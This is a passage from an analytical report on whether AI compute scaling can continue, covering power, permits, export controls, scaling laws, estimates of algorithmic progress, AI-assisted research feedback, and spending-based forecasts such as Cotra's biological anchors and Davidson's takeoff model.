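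Permits are harder to speed up with money. Between 2010 and 2018, full federal environmental reviews in the United States took about four and a half years on average. Many data centres don't need such a review, but new power lines and chip factories sometimes do. A company can, however, apply for permits before it has raised the money to build.

### Export controls and local restrictions

American export controls limit which chips China can buy. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

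Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the American rules. At the end of 2024, the H20 offered about a third as much peak performance per dollar as the H100, and about a fifth as much as the GB200. It does better at running models than this suggests, because it has plenty of memory. Its sales fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third, after the American government began to require licences and China discouraged its companies from buying it.

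Some buyers get around the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade records can differ for other reasons. Even if smuggling explains the whole gap, it amounts to about 1% of the $316 billion that buyers worldwide spent on AI chips in those two years.

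China's own chips haven't closed the gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Chinese chipmakers can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so they use older ones and print each layer in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips. So more money buys much less compute in China than the identity implies. The effect is smaller for the world as a whole, because chips that Nvidia can't sell to China can go to other customers while supplies are short.

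Local restrictions work in a similar way. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed in 2022, and Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped new connections around Dublin in the early 2020s. Such limits mostly move projects elsewhere, since a model trained in Texas can serve customers in Dublin. They would slow overall construction only if many places with spare power adopted them at once.

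Disputes over who pays for the grid can also hold up a project. Amazon wanted to raise its purchases from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania data centre from 300 megawatts to 960. Two utilities objected that Amazon would avoid its share of grid costs, and federal regulators rejected the plan in November 2024. Amazon later agreed to take the power through the grid. War is a less predictable risk. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote in *Our latest work* that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow the expansion of data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the build-out.

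### Could scaling continue to 2030?

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) was the first detailed attempt to assess all these limits together. The compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would need about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The study estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow.

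| Limit | What one developer might have by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power from sites across the United States | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
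| Latency | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency is the time that unavoidable delays add to training. A model learns in steps, and each step can start only when the previous one has finished. If a step takes at least two seconds, a nine-month run can include at most about 12 million steps, however many chips the developer owns. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text improves the model very little.

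The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips. The chips and their supporting equipment needed 27 megawatts. In the study's projection, the 2030 run uses 5,000 times as much computation, but chips are four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic doubles that efficiency, and training lasts three times as long. The last three changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama used, or 6 gigawatts.

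To estimate supply, Epoch AI assumed that American data centre capacity would grow by 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the leading company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, it would have about 8 GW. Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be feasible, and that power would be the first limit and chips the second.

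Capacity has since grown faster than the study's central estimate, which was that the leading company would have about 10 GW in 2030. OpenAI plans to reach that level in 2027, and AI was already using tens of gigawatts worldwide by mid-2026. Chip supply also looks less restrictive. The central estimate for 2030 was 100 million H100-equivalents for one training run. Companies had bought 20 million in total by the end of 2025, and if that total grows 2.5-fold each year, it will reach 125 million by the end of 2027.

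The 80% assumption now looks the weakest. In 2024 OpenAI spent only about 7% of its computing budget on final training runs, and it has many more customers to serve now. A developer could have enough power and chips for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP and still use them for other work.

Epoch AI's later studies reached the same broad conclusion. In April 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would contain 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW, with power the most likely obstacle, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. A later paper with EPRI, the power industry's research institute, estimated that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* found that growth could continue to the end of the decade, and named a change in investors' mood, tight regulation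 and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Do longer lead times slow growth?

A supply that is feasible by 2030 may still arrive late. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that compute growth would slow because larger projects have longer lead times, meaning more time between planning a project and putting the resulting model into use.

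| Developer's investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

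On these figures, every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. That alone wouldn't slow growth very much. If every project takes three years but a company starts one twice as large each year, its capacity still doubles every year. Edelman and Ho also assume that investors won't commit to the next project until they have seen what the last one earns. They point out that in an economic model, the optimal investment is to spend $25 trillion on AI at once, which no investor would risk on such uncertain returns. If investors wait, a longer project delays every later one.

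In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that longer lead times would push this back to about 2035. A simple formula gives similar dates. If compute grows by a factor g in each round of investment, the first round takes a year, and each tenfold increase makes a round d years longer, then n rounds take about

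n + d × log₁₀(g) × n² / 2

years. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 rounds. With d at one year, they take about 10 years, of which nearly five are delay. With d at four months, which Edelman and Ho consider plausible, the delay is only about 1.6 years, and OpenAI would get there around 2032.

Edelman and Ho discuss several ways around the problem. Investors might learn to predict returns from tests of a model, without waiting for sales. Governments could speed up construction, as in a wartime programme, and robots might eventually do some of the building. Colossus 1 shows that an unusually determined company can build in months a data centre that would normally take one or two years. Edelman and Ho doubt that these measures together would prevent a slowdown.

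Investors have been less patient than the argument assumes. OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, and Anthropic has already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future computing capacity. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW by the end of 2027, its servers and networking will have cost about $290 billion at today's prices, well above the roughly $110 billion implied by Edelman and Ho's trend even without any delay.

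It is also about the level at which they expected developers to need new chip factories. A factory started in 2026 won't open until 2030 or 2031, so OpenAI's chips for 2027 will have to come from factories that already exist or are nearly finished. This may be possible for processors, because most advanced production still goes to phones, computers and other products. There is much less packaging and memory to take from buyers outside AI, so OpenAI would have to take most of what it needs from other AI companies.

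## Turning computing power into better AI systems

A developer that gets ten times as much computing power can build a better model, but not one that is ten times better. Part of the gain comes from training larger models on more data, and the size of that part is fairly predictable. The rest comes from better methods, which researchers find by running experiments, and is much harder to forecast.

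### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its error is high when it gave a low probability to the piece that actually came next. Some error always remains, because nobody can predict every word. The part that better training can still remove is the reducible error. It falls with training compute roughly as

reducible error = a × C^(−b)

where C is training compute and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. A formula of this kind is a scaling law.

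If b is 0.05, about the value OpenAI researchers published in 2020, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what is left. Halving the reducible error takes about a million times the compute.

Later fits show error falling faster as compute grows, partly because the 2020 researchers did not subtract the error that no model can remove. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a fitted exponent of 0.093 and cites other fits of up to 0.154. At 0.093, ten times the compute removes 19% of the reducible error, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. At 0.154, the figures are 30% and 90 times.

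A developer also has to decide how to use the extra compute. The 2020 study found that most of it should go into larger models. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow by the same factor, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Because training compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text.

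### Why a small fall in error can matter

Gundlach and colleagues put the irreducible error at 1.9, on a scale where zero would mean perfect prediction. Suppose a model has another 1.0 of reducible error. With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts its total error from 2.90 to 2.79. The typical probability it gives to the correct next piece of text rises only from 5.5% to 6.1%.

That average doesn't show where the improvement happens. Most pieces of text are easy to predict or nearly random, and only a few depend on following an argument or getting a calculation right. Small differences in reliability also matter more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.5% per step increases that to 61%.

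Test scores can jump for another reason. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

Here s is large if the questions are all about equally hard. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. If s is 4 and a benchmark's difficulty is one year's progress above the best model's capability, the top score goes from 10% to 90% in two years, even though capability rises at a constant rate.

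Ho and colleagues also found that a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, grows about 40-fold with each extra unit of capability. In three families of Meta's Llama models, ten times the training compute added about 0.39 units on average. Together, these results imply that ten times the compute makes the time horizon about four times as long, with a range of 2.8 to 5.5 times across the Llama families.

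*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tested the relationship more directly by comparing small and large models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the training methods stay the same. Time horizon rose roughly as a power of compute over about four orders of magnitude, and a single exponent explained 91% of the variation within families. The curve flattened somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained the small and large Llama models on the same amount of text instead of giving the large ones more.

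### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Until 2024, developers used most of their training compute to teach models to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They have since used much more than before for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding.

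Much of the compute for reinforcement learning goes to running the model. If a model attempts each of a million problems 64 times and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 640 billion tokens in a single pass through the problems. Memory and fast inference therefore matter for training as well as for serving customers.

Reinforcement learning also taught models to reason at length before answering, so developers can get better answers by spending more on inference. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pretraining compute, at a substantially higher cost per answer.

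Ho and colleagues found that capability grew faster in this period, rising by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. But the change came several months before the first reasoning models, so those models can't be the whole explanation. The method is also prone to false positives. It detected an acceleration in 38% of tests on artificial data that had none.

Developers have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't say how much another tenfold increase in the computing power used for it would improve models. For pretraining, they can at least start from a known relationship between computing power and prediction error.

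### How fast methods improve

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = A × C

where C is physical training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods, relative to some starting year. If a developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and its methods need only a third as much compute as last year's, its effective compute is 3 × 10^26 FLOP by last year's standard. When physical compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

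For several years, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance fell by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a separate study of prices gave similar rates, of three to four times a year. Whitfill and colleagues got 3.5 times from their data on task length.

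Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. Ho and colleagues put the rate at about 6× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, puts it at 16× to 60×. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of 10×.

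| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks | 3.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6 times (range 1–50) |
| Epoch AI | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10 times (range 2–50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 times |

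The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at models that set new records, while MIRI looked at how little compute later models needed to match a level already reached. Matching is easier because a later model can learn from an earlier one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it learned from, using 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

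The estimates are also very sensitive to how much of the improvement researchers credit to compute. Ho and colleagues first estimated how much capability extra compute adds within a family of models, with only four models in each family, then attributed the remaining gains to better methods. They estimated that efficiency rose fourfold a year when they used the relationship between compute and capability from Llama 2, and 20-fold when they used the weaker relationship from Llama 3.1.

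MIRI fitted a separate trend for each level of capability in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, and its estimate depends on how those trends are averaged. The median trend is a 16-fold gain a year, while an average with subjective weights gives 60-fold. One concern raised in the discussion of the paper was that some trends start from Grok, an outlier, but three levels without such models still show gains of 16- to 26-fold. Another was that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. The paper's forecast for the following year was a 20-fold gain, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

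Some of what these studies call algorithmic progress comes from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) points to developers' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that prepare training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Developers have also replaced raw web pages with carefully filtered text and text that other models wrote for training. Epoch AI finds better data a persuasive partial explanation, because capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute.

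### Gains that appear only at scale

The usual definition of effective compute assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations since 2012. Most of the innovations cut the compute needed by less than half, and together they made training about eight times as efficient. Even with published estimates for innovations they didn't test, the total efficiency gain was less than 100 times, compared with the standard estimate of 22,000 times for 2012 to 2023.

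The researchers then compared how two designs improve with size. The transformer, which underlies today's language models, has a steeper scaling law than the LSTM, the design it replaced, so its advantage grows with scale. If the exponents were 0.10 for the transformer and 0.07 for the LSTM, and the two performed equally well at 10^15 FLOP, a transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP would match an LSTM trained with 19 times as much. To match a transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, an LSTM would need 1,000 times as much.

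In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and one twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. The change to Chinchilla scaling multiplies that by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains.

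If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas came from spending more on two old ones. The efficiency advantage of newer transformers over an LSTM grew by 63% a year as developers made the models larger, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stayed at twofold.

The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, but the conclusions concern runs about 100,000 times larger. This is a serious weakness in the evidence, because a small error in either exponent becomes a large one when extrapolated that far. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in each direction, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain. They did not test better data, and their study ends before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a separate review by University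 of Chicago researchers, which also found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

### How spending produces ideas

Economists describe research with a formula that Charles Jones developed in 1995 for the economy as a whole. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A, the efficiency of methods, improves. E is the compute developers use for experiments, which account for most of their research compute, and θ is a constant.

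The exponent λ measures how much discoveries speed up as experimental compute increases. If λ is 1, doubling compute doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, for example because teams test the same ideas, doubling compute raises the speed by only 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a given amount of compute produces the same percentage improvement however advanced the methods are. If β is 1, that compute produces the same absolute improvement, which is a shrinking percentage as methods advance.

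To find the long-run growth rate, divide both sides by A. The growth rate of A, written g_A, is then

g_A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

As A rises, the first factor pulls this rate down, and as E rises, the second pushes it up. If E grows at a rate g_E, the two effects balance when β × g_A = λ × g_E, so the steady rate is

g_A = (λ / β) × g_E

If λ and β are equal, the efficiency of methods grows as fast as experimental compute. With compute growing 2.5 times a year, efficiency does too. If λ is half of β, efficiency grows each year by a factor of the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6. The ratio λ/β relates continuous growth rates, so it acts as an exponent on the yearly multiple.

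A one-off increase in spending therefore has a limited effect. If λ equals β, doubling experimental compute once eventually makes methods twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, but efficiency then returns to its previous growth rate. Steady progress requires experimental compute to keep growing. Suppose both exponents are 1 and efficiency has been tripling every year. If experimental compute stopped growing, efficiency would increase only about 6.5-fold over the next five years, instead of 243-fold.

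A slowdown in spending slows the growth of effective compute in two ways. Physical compute grows more slowly, and so does spending on the experiments that improve algorithms. If developers spend a constant share of their budgets on experiments, halving the growth rate of physical compute eventually halves the growth rate of effective compute.

### Can researchers replace compute?

The formula leaves out people. Whitfill and colleagues add them by replacing E with E^(1−α) × L^α, where L is the amount of research labour and α is its weight. The steady rate becomes

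g_A = (λ / β) × ((1 − α) × g_E + α × g_L)

If λ equals β and labour has a weight of one third, efficiency almost doubles each year when experimental compute grows by a factor of 2.5 and the number of researchers grows by 20%. If compute were the only input, efficiency would grow by a factor of 2.5 each year.

This version assumes that labour and compute can replace each other moderately well. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The value of σ matters a lot when one input becomes abundant. Suppose both inputs start with equal weight, and a developer then gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more compute. If σ is 2, its research effort grows about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, its research effort roughly doubles, and adding even more researchers could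 not raise it beyond that.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. From 27 yearly observations of the companies' estimated pay, staff numbers and compute costs, they reached two opposite answers.

In the first calculation, σ is 2.58, so researchers can easily substitute for compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. The second calculation counts experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Such experiments became more expensive even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Here σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and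 a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't substitute for experiments at all.

Neither estimate is reliable. If raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the first estimate, but it did. The second relies on the assumption that each company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Whitfill and Wu admit that this amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant, and that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI suggest that experiments used several times as much compute as final training runs.

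How much a company gains from hiring researchers without adding chips may depend on how well experiments work at small scale. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of full size, they can save a lot of compute by designing experiments cleverly. But Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the best ideas show their value only in large runs, in which case additional researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips.

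### Data, feedback and the cost of answers

Training data is one input that developers can't easily increase by spending more. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens. Under Chinchilla scaling, a run with 5,000 times as much compute would need about 70 times as much data, or roughly a quadrillion tokens. The low end of Epoch AI's range for the data available by 2030 is 400 trillion tokens, so text might run short. Developers can spend money on generating more text with models, but they have to check that training on it improves the next model.

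Data for reinforcement learning is easier to buy. Companies can pay specialists to write problems, and programmers to build practice environments in which a model uses software and gets a score. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including such environments, according to Epoch AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, while practice environments could keep improving, especially if AI systems help to design them.

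Reliable feedback gets scarcer as tasks get longer. A computer can check a short program within seconds, but a plan for a new business takes much longer to check, and the business may fail for reasons unrelated to the plan. In 90 days of training, a model can go through almost 13,000 rounds of attempts if each round lasts ten minutes, but only 90 if each lasts a day. More chips allow more attempts in every round, but they don't shorten a task that depends on customers, chemical reactions or human judges.

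Longer reasoning also adds to the cost of every answer. Suppose a developer can get the same improvement from $1 billion of extra training or from longer reasoning that adds 10 cents per answer. Longer reasoning is cheaper for a billion answers, where it adds $100 million, but for 100 billion answers it adds $10 billion, and the extra training is cheaper.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considers this a reason to expect slower progress. In 2025 he argued, from charts OpenAI had published, that much of the gain from reasoning models came from letting them write longer answers. By his reading, it took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. Epoch AI's work on prices suggests the opposite. In the same year it found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with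 a median of 50.

Both can be right, because Ord is concerned with the cost of reaching a new level of capability and Epoch AI measured the cost of repeating an old one. If an answer costs $100 when a model can first produce it and the price falls tenfold a year, it costs $1 two years later. By then, the hardest answers that models have just become able to produce may cost $300. Falling prices help most customers, who can wait. Ord's concern applies more to developers, who need the best available model to speed up their own research and have to pay for it when it is most expensive.

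### When AI does the research

If AI systems can do research, spending on inference adds to L, the research labour in the formula. Better models then help produce better methods, which lead to better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gathers what developers have reported about this so far.

Anthropic says the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey for the release of its Mythos Preview model, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The company also found that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it must have started below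 1%.

These measures probably overstate the effect on research. Lines of code are an input, and AI tends to write more of them for the same job. Coding is also only part of a project. If it takes 40% of the time and becomes eight times faster, the project becomes only about 1.5 times faster. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers were slower with AI tools but thought they were faster. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below Anthropic's figure of four. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which uses a measure based on actual contributions, reports that the share of working days on which people working on OpenAI's Codex tool merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

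Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be to keep accelerating progress without any growth in compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues on a different scale. The condition is

r × u × 6.5 > 1

Here r, which equals λ/β, is the percentage improvement in methods from 1% more research effort, and u is the proportional increase in research productivity from one more point on the index. A 1% improvement in methods raises the index by 0.065 points, which gives the 6.5. Methods and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1. The loop then sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

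Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. To reach the threshold for self-sustaining feedback, they would have had to become around ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, and they think even the fourfold estimate is too high.

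The 9% is an average, and the latest models may have a stronger effect than earlier ones. Suppose productivity rose by 30% over the first eight points and reached four times its original level over the next eight. The gain over those last eight points would be about 14% per point, just below the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research effort still triples, r rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. With the 2.1-fold annual progress that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, the threshold rises to about 23%. Research effort may have grown faster than threefold recently because developers now run so many agents, which would raise the threshold.

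Feedback below the threshold still raises the return on spending. At 9% per point, a 1% improvement in methods leads to a further 0.59%, then another 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. If AI had only doubled productivity over the 16 points, the total would be about 1.4%. Either way, a developer gets more from its research budget than the older figures imply, as long as compute for experiments doesn't become the limit.

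That condition is demanding. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that even unlimited AI labour would not produce explosive progress unless ideas became easier to find as methods advanced. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better AI can add to research, by doing more work per unit of compute and by taking over tasks that only people could do before, but its model omits the need for experiments.

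Early results suggest that AI agents quickly run out of easy improvements. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human programmers also compete. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents were cheaper at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per attempt. Uneven progress can also limit overall gains, since training can't cost less than the parts that AI fails to improve.

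Methods that work only at large scale would leave AI researchers dependent on new data centres. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that people may have found such methods because they were building larger models at the time. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do.

In a second loop, better AI systems earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their estimate, partly because it is slower. This loop also depends on progress in work that customers pay for, while the research loop requires only systems that are good at improving AI. Such systems could advance quickly in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, and much more slowly in work where feedback takes months.

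## Forecasting models that start from spending

To put a date on more capable AI, a forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute a system needs and how quickly developers will get it. If the system needs R times as much as the best current one, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it arrives in

ln(R) / ln(g)

years. A thousandfold increase takes three years at tenfold growth and five years at fourfold growth. Spending affects g directly by buying chips and indirectly by paying for the experiments that improve methods. The best-known models treat these two effects very differently, and their dates range from the 2050s to 2027.

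### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She started from the human brain, which shows that a finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence.

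It isn't obvious which computation to count, so Cotra used six answers, as Epoch AI explains. One is everything a person's brain computes by adulthood. Another is everything animal brains computed throughout evolution. She weighted the answers by how plausible she found them and combined them into a distribution. She then projected spending on the largest training run, the price of compute and the efficiency of methods, and calculated when affordable compute would reach the requirement. Her median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100.

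For spending, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP. This was close to actual spending. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, probably cost a few hundred million dollars to train. If OpenAI spends $25 billion to $32 billion on research compute in 2026 and a tenth of it goes to final training runs, those runs will cost $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion in total. Cotra's projection for that year is $1.4 billion for a single run. Her projection excludes the cost of experiments, which is much larger.

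Her assumption about hardware was a little pessimistic. She expected the price of compute to halve every two and a half years, which means about 32% more compute per dollar each year. Epoch AI puts the annual gain at 45% for the chips sold from 2023 to 2025.

Cotra's main error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later measurements, using a review by John Crox. Cotra expected methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's standard estimate is 200%, or threefold. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that matching a 2012 network from Hinton's group took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't tune their methods on a system nobody has built yet. Later research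 found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where the simple gains have already been made.

When a forecast's compute requirement is far off, an error in the assumed growth rate can shift the predicted date by years. GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, so a requirement of 10^35 FLOP was 12 orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the rate that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra, it reaches that requirement in just under 22 years. Correcting only the rate at which methods improve, to threefold a year, shortens this to 13 years and moves the date from 2042 to 2033. Cotra's actual median was later than 2042 because growth slows in her model as spending approaches its ceiling.

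Many critics focused on the compute requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and questions whether it should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. This wide range harmed the forecast less than the error about algorithms did. According to Astral Codex Ten, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and using only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

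Marius Hobbhahn, another early critic, objected that Cotra used single numbers rather than ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress. In the example above, a forecaster who thought 30% and 200% equally likely would have given 2033 a 50% chance. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on its own development until it reaches the requirement. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, dropped this assumption in a 2023 model. He kept Cotra's framework but let AI take over cognitive tasks gradually as effective compute grows. As AI takes over each task, research on algorithms and chips speeds up, and investors spend more because AI's economic value is growing.

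The effect of automation on research is small at first and then grows quickly. If people concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, research can go 1.25 times as fast when 20% of its tasks are automated, twice as fast at 50%, and ten times as fast at 90%. These are upper limits because researchers still need compute for their experiments.

Davidson's other important input is the gap in effective compute between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year and automation did not speed it up, crossing the gap would take about seven years. Because automation does speed it up, he put the chance of crossing the gap in under three years at about 50%.

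The model's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here AI that can do essentially all cognitive work, was 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into it, the date moved to 2030. The new date is much closer to current opinion, but this is weak evidence for the model, because Crox changed only the growth rates and kept Davidson's guesses about how much compute AGI needs. The weakest part is the gap of 10,000, which nobody has measured. If the last few tasks need far more compute than the others, the last stage before AGI will take much longer.

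### GATE and the missing trillions

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates how much companies should spend on AI, whereas Cotra and Davidson relied on judgements about how much companies would be willing to spend. The model combines a compute-based account of AI development with a model of how automation spreads through the economy and a standard model of economic growth.

In each period the economy divides its output between consumption and several kinds of investment, including AI chips and research. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute left for running AI determines how much of that work it does. Automation raises output, part of which pays for more compute. The model solves for the spending path that maximizes the total value of people's consumption over time, with later consumption counted for less. Expanding very quickly costs extra, as it does in practice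 when many buyers compete for the same chips.

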